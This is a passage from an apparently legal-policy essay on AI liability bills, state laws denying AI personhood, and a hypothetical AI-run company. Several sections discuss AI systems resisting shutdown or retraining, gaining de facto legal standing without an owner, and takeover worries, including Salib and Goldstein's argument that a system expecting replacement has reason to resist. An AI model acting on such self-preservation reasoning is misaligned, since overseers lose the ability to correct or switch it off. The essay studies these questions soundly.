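In the autumn of 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Days later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

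Earlier proposals focused on customers. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would make a developer liable to people harmed by its product if it failed to take reasonable care in designing it, and would limit the use of contracts to escape that liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn included sections with the same headings in her Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would also change Section 230, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Rules about defective products fit less well when an AI agent enters a company's computers, because the company never bought or used the product.

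The proposed SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A victim would not need to find anyone who meant to do harm, or to have been the developer's customer. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor that lets states adopt stronger protections.

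All these proposals would fill the gap by attaching the agent's conduct to a company. None of them would make the agent a defendant.

### Putting the system on trial

Police have seized a program's purchases at least once. In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random goods from an illegal online market and have them sent to an art gallery in St Gallen. One parcel contained ecstasy pills. Police took the computer and everything it had bought, and the prosecutor later returned it all except the drugs and charged nobody. The artists announced, partly as a joke, that both they and the program had been cleared. The case resembled the intrusions in that the program chose the drugs, at random, and the artists had not asked for any.

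In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued that courts could convict an AI system itself. A crime usually requires an act and a state of mind, such as knowledge. Hallevy held that an advanced system could meet both requirements because it can take in facts, process them and act on them. He also adapted human punishments to software, with deletion replacing the death penalty, a period switched off replacing prison, and work replacing a fine if the system had no money.

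Much of this punishment would fall on someone other than the AI system. If a court orders a system to spend a month on public work, its owner loses a month of the system's use. Switching off one copy for a month does little to a model that runs in thousands of copies, since the company can start another. Hallevy can reply that fining a corporation also hurts its shareholders, but a corporation has its own money, which it cannot replace by copying, and managers who will try to avoid the next fine.

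In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott, who argued the DABUS cases, and the philosopher Alexander Sarch considered punishing AI systems for crimes where no human is identifiably to blame. They found a coherent case for it, since a conviction could express society's condemnation and might make developers more careful. But they rejected the idea because it would require radical changes in the law, and they thought modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with more civil liability, would work better. The Hawley–Murphy bill is roughly the kind of change they favored.

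A simpler objection, and the main one for a victim who wants compensation, is that an AI system has nothing to pay with. Compulsory insurance would have the same problem as the European Parliament's electronic persons, since a human or a company would have to pay for it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, instead proposes letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts. A system with property could lose it in a lawsuit. On that view, AI systems need rights before liability can work. The proposal would also give a careless developer the shield that Bryson and her co-authors feared, unless the developer remained liable too.

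*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe of LawAI and his co-authors, proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, such as a duty not to break into computers, without giving them rights or making them persons. Developers would have to design agents that refuse illegal orders, and the government might be allowed to use only such agents. The proposal would not rely on fining or jailing the agent. A court could judge an agent's conduct against these duties even when no human intended the act, and a person or company would still pay for any damage.

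## State laws that say AI is not a person, 2022–2026

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would declare that an AI model is not a legal person. Four American states have enacted similar laws: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states, including those four, where legislators have introduced such bills. Sponsors of the earliest laws were mainly worried about personhood for rivers and elephants, and the laws listed AI among other things that could not be persons.

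### Idaho's tree, orangutan and robot brothel

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House of Representatives, told a committee about a tree that owned itself. The next week she also mentioned an orangutan with legal rights and a brothel staffed by robots. Liebman (2026), a law professor who directs an animal law programme, describes the hearings in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* and thinks supporters used apocryphal stories to create a moral panic.

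Nichols was concerned about land, saying that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative think tank, favoured the bill because property rights include the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. Florida had acted on a similar concern in 2020, when it barred local governments from recognising rights of nature after Orange County residents tried to use such rights to protect two rivers.

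Accounts of Idaho's law disagree about its number and date. Liebman writes that House Bill 647 became law, and AI Frontiers puts the enactment in late 2022. The official record, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), settles both points. The committee introduced House Bill 720 on 1 March 2022, the House passed it by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March. It took effect on 1 July. House Bill 647 was an earlier version that the House sent back to committee on 25 February, according to LegiScan's *ID H0647* (2022). That version had no clause protecting companies, and it denied personhood to "animals", where the law now has "nonhuman animals". (A strict biologist could have argued that the first wording covered the people of Idaho.)

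The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that AI, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood" in Idaho. It preserves the status of corporations, municipalities and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. The two-sentence law does not define personhood or identify who might otherwise have granted it.

### North Dakota changes a definition

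North Dakota Representative Cole Christensen got the idea for his bill from an article about rivers as legal persons and another about whether AI could be an inventor. The original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies, although it exempted existing ones. It would have barred all the listed entities from "any right personhood entails".

His supporters gave other reasons, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023). A policy analyst from a Christian family organisation argued that rights come from God and mentioned a man who had married his computer. An electrical engineer warned that if an AI system did harm and there was "no person and bank account to sue", whoever built it would face no consequences. The state's Catholic Conference opposed the bill.

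A Senate committee then replaced the bill's whole text. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, which the governor signed in April 2023, only amends the definition of "person" for the state code. The definition covers individuals, organisations and government bodies, and excludes "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object".

### Utah's list of eleven

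Utah's law began as a response to campaigners who wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake, as a supporter explained in Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against "Nature Rights"* (2024). Its sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, also mentioned Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The House passed the bill 58–11 and the Senate 19–6, along party lines, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. It took effect on 1 May 2024.

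Under the Utah Code, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including AI, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The term covers courts, the legislature, local councils, and any state or local body that makes rules or decides cases.

Other legislators copied the list. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and three months later a state representative introduced a bill with the same eleven categories. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation concerned with AI consciousness, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that bills in South Carolina and Missouri also used them.

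### Tennessee and the robot chief executives

By 2025 AI had become the main subject of these bills. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, a Wyoming candidate who had tried to run an AI system for office, and deaths that sponsors linked to AI companions.

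The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) kept corporations, firms, companies and associations in the definition of "person" but excluded AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine". The original bill also defined "life" and "natural person", but the summary of the enacted version mentions only "person". The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), and it became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026.

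### Two kinds of law

The Idaho and Utah statutes ban AI personhood, while those in North Dakota and Tennessee only changed the meaning of a word. AI Frontiers describes all four as bans.

| State | What the law does | Where it applies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI | The whole state; names no particular body | Keep their status |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Excludes AI from the word "person" | The state code, unless the context requires otherwise | Count as persons |
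| Utah, 2024 | Forbids granting or recognising AI personhood | Courts, legislature, councils and many agencies | Not on the list |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" | The state code | Count as persons |

A definition of "person" matters only where a statute uses the word. If a North Dakota statute lets "any person" apply for a licence, an AI system cannot apply. But a later statute could give AI systems a power under another name, as the federal bill on prescribing would do with the term "practitioner". The definition would also not bind a judge deciding a common-law question, where no statute is involved, though she would probably take it as a sign of what legislators wanted.

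Utah's law may be harder to get around, depending on how courts read one phrase. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual", or of some other kind of person. A Utah court could still let an AI system hold one right, such as a claim to a bank balance, if the phrase means the full set of rights and obligations. If it means any of them, the law also blocks the gradual route that the bundle theory describes. Both sides in a lawsuit over the law seem to read it the second way. The challengers complain that it forbids any legal right, and the state's lawyers discuss personhood "for purposes of the right to contract".

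On that broader view, Utah has excluded duties as well as rights. O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without making them persons, but any such duty recognised by a Utah court would be one of the "obligations" in the definition.

North Dakota came close to explicitly blocking AI systems from gaining rights piece by piece. Christensen's phrase about "any right personhood entails" would have done so, but the Senate committee removed it in its rewrite.

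### The lawsuit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought Happy's case, sued Utah on 29 January 2025 together with a local lawyer, Joel Ban. Their *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law violates four clauses of Utah's constitution. It does not ask the court to recognise any animal as a person.

Their main argument is that the law violates the separation of powers, because courts have decided for centuries who can hold rights at common law and the legislators of 2024 dictated the result of cases that nobody had yet brought. They use much the same reasoning to claim that the law takes over the judicial function. They also argue that it binds future legislatures, which Utah's constitution does not allow, and that it leaves nobody able to enforce a trust for a pet.

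The Utah Attorney General's Office's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) answers that Utah's legislature may override common law, as the state's supreme court accepted in 2019, and that a later legislature can repeal the statute like any other. The state has the stronger argument on both points. The argument about pets is also weak, at least where a trust works like the one in Kansas, because a human enforces it and the dog needs no rights in court. But the state's lawyers concede that the legislature cannot override decisions based on the constitution. If Utah's judges found that the state constitution protected some nonhuman entity, the constitution would override the statute.

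The court may never reach these arguments. The state says the Nonhuman Rights Project has suffered no injury of its own, and that someone with a real stake, such as a relative disputing a pet trust, should bring the case instead. Utah courts used to make an exception for questions of great public importance, but the legislature abolished it with effect from 7 May 2025, while the state's motion was before the judge. Davis, a lawyer for the group, reported in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the group had opposed the motion on 4 April 2025. The case was still pending in June 2026.

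The complaint also claims that the law puts corporate personhood in doubt. When a reporter asked Brooks whether companies should lose their legal personhood, he would not say, and he described the bill's purpose as "to define personhood as a human being". The text does not define personhood that way, since companies are not among the eleven categories and the definition of legal personhood mentions persons "other than an individual".

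### Ohio's bill and the others like it

The bills of 2025 and 2026 are longer. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced, has twelve sections. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar them from marrying a human being or another AI system, owning property, or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Any appointment of an AI system to such a post would be void.

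The bill is more useful on liability than any of the enacted statutes. It states that an AI system cannot be liable and assigns liability to the owner or user who directed it, and to the developer or manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. It would also let victims seek damages from the people behind a company that was deliberately underfunded to avoid paying them. The delivery business split among 100 small companies might fall under that rule if a victim could prove the motive.

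But the drafting is careless. "Owner" includes anyone who creates or operates an AI system, so a company that builds and runs its own chatbot would be both owner and developer. One sentence would make it responsible for any harm, and the next only for defects. Another section attributes all assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Read literally, this would make a bank the owner of any customer savings its software manages.

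Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act and Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 contained similar declarations and lists of prohibitions. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Oklahoma's House passed his bill 94–2 in March 2026.

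None of these bills had become law by 1 September 2026, when AI Frontiers counted only the four earlier statutes. Missouri, Wisconsin and Oklahoma had finished their regular sessions by then, so sponsors there will have to reintroduce their bills in 2027. Ohio's bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before its term ends in December 2026.

### What the four laws leave alone

None of the enacted laws covers who may run a company. AI Frontiers notes that someone might therefore be able to set up a corporation and have AI agents that are not persons operate it. Liebman mentions scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI systems operate. The conflict is hard to find in the text, since the personhood would belong to the company. Tennessee's 2022 law letting a smart contract manage a company also appears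 to remain in force under the new definition, because the 2026 act amended only the general definitions in the state's code. Ohio's bill would have barred AI systems from being managers, but a company like Ruth's, which has no members and has only promised to follow a program's decisions, could argue that it had not appointed a manager.

The laws also leave contract law unchanged, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) never treated programs as persons. Nor do they affect the Utah agreement on renewing prescriptions, which gives permission to the company Doctronic rather than to its AI.

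A state can define words in its own code but not in an act of Congress or the US Constitution. If Congress made AI systems persons for some federal purpose, a federal court in Idaho would follow Congress. Utah's definition covers only rights and obligations "under the laws of this state".

Federal courts apply state law in two situations. They use it to decide ordinary contract and injury disputes between citizens of different states. They also generally use the law of the state where the court sits to decide whether a party that is neither a human being nor a corporation can sue. If an AI system tried to sue in its own name in federal court in Boise, the judge would therefore probably apply Idaho's statute.

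Free-speech challenges to limits on what chatbots may write are different, because the state could not answer them by arguing that a chatbot is not a person. A reader who brings such a challenge relies on her own right, and a company relies on its own right or its customers'.

### Arguments over ruling it out now

The best argument for these bans is the history of the railroads. Companies gained the protection of the Fourteenth Amendment without a vote in any legislature or a reasoned Supreme Court opinion. A statute makes elected legislators decide the question in advance, and a Utah judge who remarked in passing that AI systems may hold some right would be contradicting state law. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, agrees that their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing such rights. But the railroads won in federal courts, on a question of federal constitutional law, where none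 of these statutes would apply.

Sponsors talk more often about blame. Maynard wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Air Canada tried something similar, but the tribunal rejected its argument without any such statute. Denying personhood also does not determine who pays. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, the agent is not the culprit under North Dakota's definition, but the victim still has to find out who is. California's AB 316 helps the victim more because it stops defendants from using the excuse that the AI acted by itself.

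Another worry is that an AI system with property rights could build up wealth at everyone else's expense, and that if AI systems could vote, a company could create any number of voters by copying one. AI Frontiers takes both risks seriously but prefers narrow bans, for example on voting or on access to bank accounts. A supporter of the broad bans can fairly answer that a narrow ban works only if its drafters anticipate the right danger.

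Some legislators see the matter as religious. Claggett relies on the doctrine that only human beings are made in the image of God, and told reporters that "it makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak". Solum's remark about talking cats suggests that the ability to speak does matter. Utah's code also makes it state policy to treat "unborn persons" as equal to born ones in their right to life, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which suggests that Utah's legislators base personhood on being human rather than on being able to think or speak.

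Liebman objects that companies are not human either, and that keeping them as persons while excluding animals and AI puts ideology ahead of consistency. Brooks could have replied that a company's rights protect the people behind it (the derivative theory), and that a river or a chatbot has no such people. That reply works for most corporations, but it would work much less well for a company that an AI system ran and no human owned. All four laws would apparently still count such a company as a person.

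*Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) argues that philosophy, law and common sense all demand these laws. AI Frontiers considers them premature, because some limited legal status might turn out to be useful. For instance, a court might control a lawbreaking AI agent by cutting off its access to computing power. This is speculative, as AI Frontiers more or less admits when it says that today's language models probably should not be persons. A ban therefore does little harm for now, and the main question is how hard it will be to undo.

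Rost answers that all of these laws are permanent. None has a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and none requires a review of the science. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would gain some kind of inner experience within ten years. He also compares the bills to a 1996 restriction on federal money for promoting gun control, after which funding for gun research fell by 96 percent, although he concedes that the AI bills do not address research funding.

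His argument about consciousness applies to fewer laws than he suggests. The statutes in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee do not mention consciousness or sentience. Ohio's bill does, and his objection to it is strong because a vote cannot change whether a machine feels anything. Claggett might defend the declaration as a legal fiction, like the Supreme Court's presumption that all of a railroad's shareholders lived in one state. But that presumption only decided which court would hear a case. Ohio's declaration would stand in the way of a law against mistreating AI systems if there were ever good evidence that they could suffer.

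Rost suggests a ten-year sunset, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the evidence had changed. Legislators can already repeal a law whenever they like, as Utah's lawyers told the court, but somebody has to raise the subject and win a majority. With a sunset clause, the law's supporters have to do that to keep it. A sunset clause would have been a small burden for supporters in Oklahoma, where a bill that passed by 94 votes to 2 should not be hard to renew.

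## What an AI-run company could do under all these rules together

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Luna chooses and prices the stock, hires the employees and writes monthly updates for the shop's blog, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The exclusion statutes would not prevent a shop like this from opening in Idaho or Utah, because they do not restrict companies.

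Suppose Nora forms an LLC called Fernhill in a state that follows the uniform act of 2006. She puts in $50,000, rents an AI agent from a developer and lets it make every decision. Fernhill sells kitchen gadgets that the agent designs. Nora reads the bank statement once a month and otherwise does nothing.

### Contracts and inventions

Fernhill can make contracts. Under UETA, the agent's orders count as the acts of whoever uses it, here the company, so nobody needs to show that Nora agreed to anything. If the agent orders a thousand boxes instead of ten, Fernhill owes the money. The company would struggle to argue that the agent ignored instructions, since Nora gave none. The agent can also hire people, as Luna does, and Fernhill becomes their employer.

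Nora's absence does the company no harm in contract law but a good deal of harm in copyright and patent law. Suppose the agent writes an instruction manual, makes the product pictures and designs a new jar opener. In the United States nobody owns the copyright in the manual or the pictures, so a rival can copy them exactly. Nora cannot claim to be their author, because she did not write a single prompt, and the Copyright Office turned Jason Allen down even though he had written 624. Nor is she the inventor of the jar opener, because she did not conceive it. If she swore that she had, she would run the same risk as the chemist who got her molecule from a model, since a court could see from the agent's logs that her oath was false.

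The agent can hire people to supply the human creativity that copyright and patents require. If Fernhill employs a designer, the company owns the copyright in whatever she creates as part of her job, and she can sign her patent rights over to it. She would have to do the creative work herself, because if she only edits a picture the agent made, the copyright covers only her edits. Fernhill can also own some things that don't need a human creator. A brand name belongs to the business that uses it in trade, even if an AI thought of it. A secret recipe for a non-stick coating is protected for as long as the company takes reasonable care to keep it secret. Fernhill would therefore have more reason than most companies to keep its inventions secret, and the public would not get the description that a patent requires.

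### Opinions and lawsuits

The state proposes a tax on parcel deliveries, and the agent writes essays against it and pays to advertise them. If the state tried to stop the campaign, Fernhill would cite *Citizens United*. The state could reply with Justice Barrett's question of whether any human chose what to say. Fernhill is an association of one citizen, who has not read the essays and may support the tax. Fernhill would do better to rely on its readers' right to receive the essays.

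Federal election rules treat a gift to a candidate from an LLC with one human owner as the owner's own gift, unless the LLC has chosen to be taxed as a corporation, in which case it may not give at all. The agent could therefore use up Nora's contribution limit for that candidate in an election without her noticing.

If an essay defames someone, Fernhill pays. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, criticize AI developers for claiming their systems' words as their own speech when a state regulates them, then disowning those words when someone sues. xAI, for example, told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot Grok was expressive. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. Stanger and Schneier want Congress to make companies liable for what their automated systems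 produce, unless a human adopts the output as their own. That exception would give Nora a reason to keep leaving the essays unread, since approving one might make her liable for it.

Fernhill can sue a customer who does not pay, and the agent can make that decision. It would need a lawyer, and the professional rules for American lawyers assume that an organisation acts through people with authority to speak for it, so a careful lawyer would check with Nora. If the case went far enough, the other side could require the company to send a human to testify on its behalf. Nora or somebody else would then have to study the logs and answer questions about decisions that no human made. Under *Hale v. Henkel*, Fernhill could not withhold those logs on the grounds that they incriminated it.

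Delaware's draft reserves the decision to sue for the company's member, but its backers Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* that an artificial intelligence company could sue "at the agent's direction".

### Losses

Suppose a jar opener shatters and injures a customer's eye, and a jury awards her $400,000. Fernhill has its $50,000 and no insurance, so the customer collects the $50,000. Nora loses what she put in but keeps her house.

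But limited liability protects Nora only as an owner, not from claims about her own carelessness. The customer could argue that it was careless to let an unsupervised agent design and sell an untested glass-gripping tool. In California, AB 316 would bar both Nora and the company from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. So the less Nora supervises, the weaker her protection may be. An owner who checked the designs, or who divided the business among a hundred small companies as in Zucca's paper, would be safer.

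Delaware's proposed company is supposed to give owners a more dependable shield. Jenkins (2026), on a website for corporate lawyers, notes that law professor Ann Lipton doubts it would. He also wonders why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

### Could the agent refuse to be switched off?

Nora can cancel the subscription at any time, and the developer can retire the model. Nora could promise in the operating agreement never to replace the agent, but as the only member she could change the agreement the next day.

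Fernhill's own rights might incidentally help the agent. If a hosting company cut off Fernhill's servers in breach of contract, Fernhill could claim damages. If officials seized the servers, it could demand the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees to companies as well as people. Either claim might keep the agent running for a while as a way of protecting the company's property.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that company law already gives every AI-run company an off-switch, because a state that creates companies can dissolve them. This is broadly right, but dissolution is slower than "off-switch" suggests. A state ordinarily needs a legal ground, such as unlawful business or unpaid fees, and the company can contest it. Dissolving Fernhill also would not delete the agent that runs it, which may be running a thousand other companies.

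The draft from the Delaware General Assembly lets the state shut a company down much faster. The secretary of state can order the company dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that its owner is "about to engage" in something contrary to public policy. The owner can appeal to a committee that the secretary of state chairs, but the draft allows no further appeal to a court. Few human managers would accept those terms, and an owner might argue that the Constitution requires a hearing before a judge.

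### Nora leaves

Suppose Nora follows Ruth's plan. She buys servers for Fernhill and replaces the rented agent with a model whose weights anyone can download, because a rented agent would still depend on its developer. She removes the 90-day rule from the operating agreement and resigns.

Fernhill can still make contracts. UETA attributes the agent's acts to the company that uses it. This is circular now that the company acts only through the agent, but nothing in the text requires a human being. The agent's own designs get no copyright or patent, as before, though Fernhill can employ a human designer. Fernhill has no members, so it can no longer argue that it speaks for them, but it can still rely on the interests of its readers.

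Fernhill probably could not bring an ordinary claim for an unpaid bill in federal court, and would have to use a state court. When Congress defined a corporation's citizenship in 1958, it left out LLCs, which did not yet exist in America. Judges still decide an LLC's citizenship by looking at its members, as John Marshall did with the bank in *Deveaux*. Fernhill has no members, so it would probably be a citizen of no state. Converting into a Delaware corporation would not help the agent, because the directors of one must be human beings.

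The company now has no owner for the liability shield to protect. The customer with the injured eye could still sue Nora over how she set up the business, but could not sue an owner for daily neglect.

The agent still has no right to keep running, but nobody now has a private right to turn it off. A creditor or a prosecutor would need a court order against the company. The state could strike Fernhill off the register for failing to pay its annual fee, but the agent is unlikely to miss the payment. This arrangement comes closer than any other possible under present law to giving an AI system de facto legal standing.

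| What Fernhill wants to do | Who holds the right | Who pays if it goes wrong | After Nora leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, sell and hire | Fernhill | Fernhill | Continues, if its bank allows |
| Own the agent's own writing and inventions | Nobody, in the United States | Fernhill, if the agent copied someone | No change |
| Own what its human employees create | Fernhill | Fernhill | Continues |
| Publish political opinions | Its readers, and perhaps Fernhill | Fernhill | Readers' right continues; Fernhill's is doubtful |
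| Sue | Fernhill | Fernhill | State courts, probably not federal ones for unpaid bills |
| Limit losses | Nora | The victim, beyond Fernhill's money | No owner left to protect |
| Keep the agent switched on | Nobody | Nobody | Still no right, but no owner to switch it off |

The agent holds none of these rights, with or without Nora. That matters less than it might seem, because without Nora, Fernhill would use nearly all of them as the agent chose. Scholars disagree about whether this is a danger or even something to aim for, and their dispute sharpened during 2026.

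### Trade as a way to keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, first circulated in 2024) proposes that legislatures deliberately give advanced AI systems much of what Fernhill would have by accident. These systems could make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. The argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether the systems feel anything.

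Suppose an AI system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The owner will want to switch off or retrain the current system. A capable system that expects this has reason to resist, and an owner who expects resistance has reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein start from this conflict and describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

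In an invented example, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein reject two remedies. Imposing duties on the system and punishing it for breaking them would add little deterrence, because it already expects the worst punishment available. A right not to be switched off would also fail, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew stronger, and because any gain for one side would be a loss for the other.

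Contracts are different because both sides gain from each one. People might give an AI computing power, for instance, in exchange for a cure for a cancer. If years of trade were worth another 10 to each side, peace would be worth 13 to each, while a surprise attack would still be worth 5 to the attacker. A side that expected peace would then keep it. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, because it would get 1 instead of 0. On these figures, trade wouldn't give either side a reason to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

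Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which they describe as intelligent agents whose goals do not match ours. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because people own corporations and receive the profits, and courts are much stronger than any company that appears before them. Nora's first arrangement would not produce the effect Salib and Goldstein want, because she collects the profits and the agent gets nothing it could lose by fighting. The version without an owner is closer to their proposal because the money stays in the company, though nobody would have planned it or checked first what the agent wanted.

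### Tools, companies and people

The earlier paper, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, shares two of its three authors with the off-switch paper, and the two papers' arguments depend on each other. In it, Alexander and colleagues warn that a legal system needs to make sense as a whole. If courts treat an advanced AI system as an object in one kind of case and as something like a person in another, the law will fill with contradictions, both within a country and between neighbouring ones. The paper asks what will happen when people want to marry their companion robots, free them, or leave them money. In the authors' view, a system has to be an object, an artificial person like a company, or a person by nature, and mixtures of these will not be coherent.

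Fernhill's example suggests that the law can tolerate more mixture than that. American judges and officials treat its agent as a tool both when it orders boxes and when it writes a manual, and they look for a person or company behind it. This is consistent as long as there is one. Corporations operated under real contradictions for a very long time. They counted as citizens when they went to federal court but could not claim a citizen's privileges in Virginia. The law survived these contradictions, but they made it unpredictable, and people paid lawyers to try to work out which rule applied.

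Several public figures fear that an AI system with rights could not be switched off. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Harari and Suleyman, who also objected to Argentina's plan. In the later paper, Alexander and Simon reply that even a natural person's rights give way to public safety. American law already allows quarantine, detention before trial and the involuntary commitment of people whose illness makes them dangerous. Pausing an AI system while keeping a copy of its weights and current state is reversible, so it resembles detention more than execution. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

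They do not think that today's language models qualify as natural persons, and they do not recommend building systems that would. Their legal argument is persuasive for a pause but less so for a system that never passes a safety review, because indefinite detention is the kind that troubles judges most. American courts nevertheless allow it for some people they find dangerous, with regular reviews.

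Alexander and Simon also disagree with Salib and Goldstein about which right would keep the peace. A company's rights might be enough for ordinary bargains, but for conflicts over survival, Alexander and Simon suspect that only the protections of a natural person would reassure an AI system, because a state can dissolve a company. Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to shut an AI system down is the one humans are least able to keep. Both positions rest on predictions about how very capable systems would reason, and nobody has tested either on such a system.

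### The slippery slope

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, conclude that almost any rights for AI start a slide towards the loss of human control. They expect this because people find it easier to see a person in an AI system than in a company, and because an AI system, unlike a railroad or a river, can argue for its own rights.

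In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, a post that accompanied the paper, Hoel (2026) writes that the shortcut he fears most is an AI system running a company. Companies already have many of a person's rights, and he argues that the AI system would gain all of them, including the right to spend money on elections. He names Delaware's proposal as the likely starting point in 2027.

Fernhill supports part of this, because its agent could spend company money on a political campaign, with or without Nora. But the agent would also have a company's weaknesses. Its records could be inspected, the state could dissolve the company, and it could not vote. Hoel warns that AI systems could outvote humanity by copying themselves, but that would require a separate decision to let them vote, and nobody in these cases has come close to making one. Copying would also add little to political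 spending, because one company can already spend as much as it likes on its own advertisements.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that courts be able to see how the systems reached their decisions. They also want developers to build networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them rights would be consistent with how we treat each other. If "control" required more than reading a bank statement, their rule on human control would stop the ownerless version of Fernhill and allow Nora's.

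Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects AI systems to gain legal rights through lawyers' analogies to companies or intelligent animals. He considers corporate speech perhaps the cleanest path to de facto personhood, since a chatbot would benefit from the rights of the company that runs it. He quotes Character Technologies' brief in the *Garcia* case, in which the company told the court that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". The company was defending the words themselves, based on its users' right to read them, but Ehrett is right that a later lawyer could take the sentence out of context and use it on a machine's behalf.

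Ehrett's animal analogy draws on the case of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, whose release the Nonhuman Rights Project sought some years before Happy's case. A New York appeals court refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held responsible for what they do. Ehrett thinks such rulings would help courts reserve rights for human beings, but they may help less than he hopes, because a language model, unlike a chimpanzee, can read a statute, explain it and usually follow it. If an AI system also had property to lose, a court that had relied only on the inability to bear duties would need another reason to reject its claim.

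Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, imagined such a case in a 2024 essay for the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, which Ehrett quotes at length. An AI system persuades a user or a court that it can think and is unhappy with its treatment. Forrest asks whether judges would then say, "Too bad, you are effectively chattel". She leaves open whether AI systems should have rights, but she expects the question to reach judges. She also points out that American law has never had one definition of a person. The jury in Solum's 1992 thought experiment had to decide nearly the same case. In both versions, the AI system makes its claim directly, as Happy's lawyers did, so the judge doesn't reach the question by adding up smaller rulings.

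### Which rulings have supported the next

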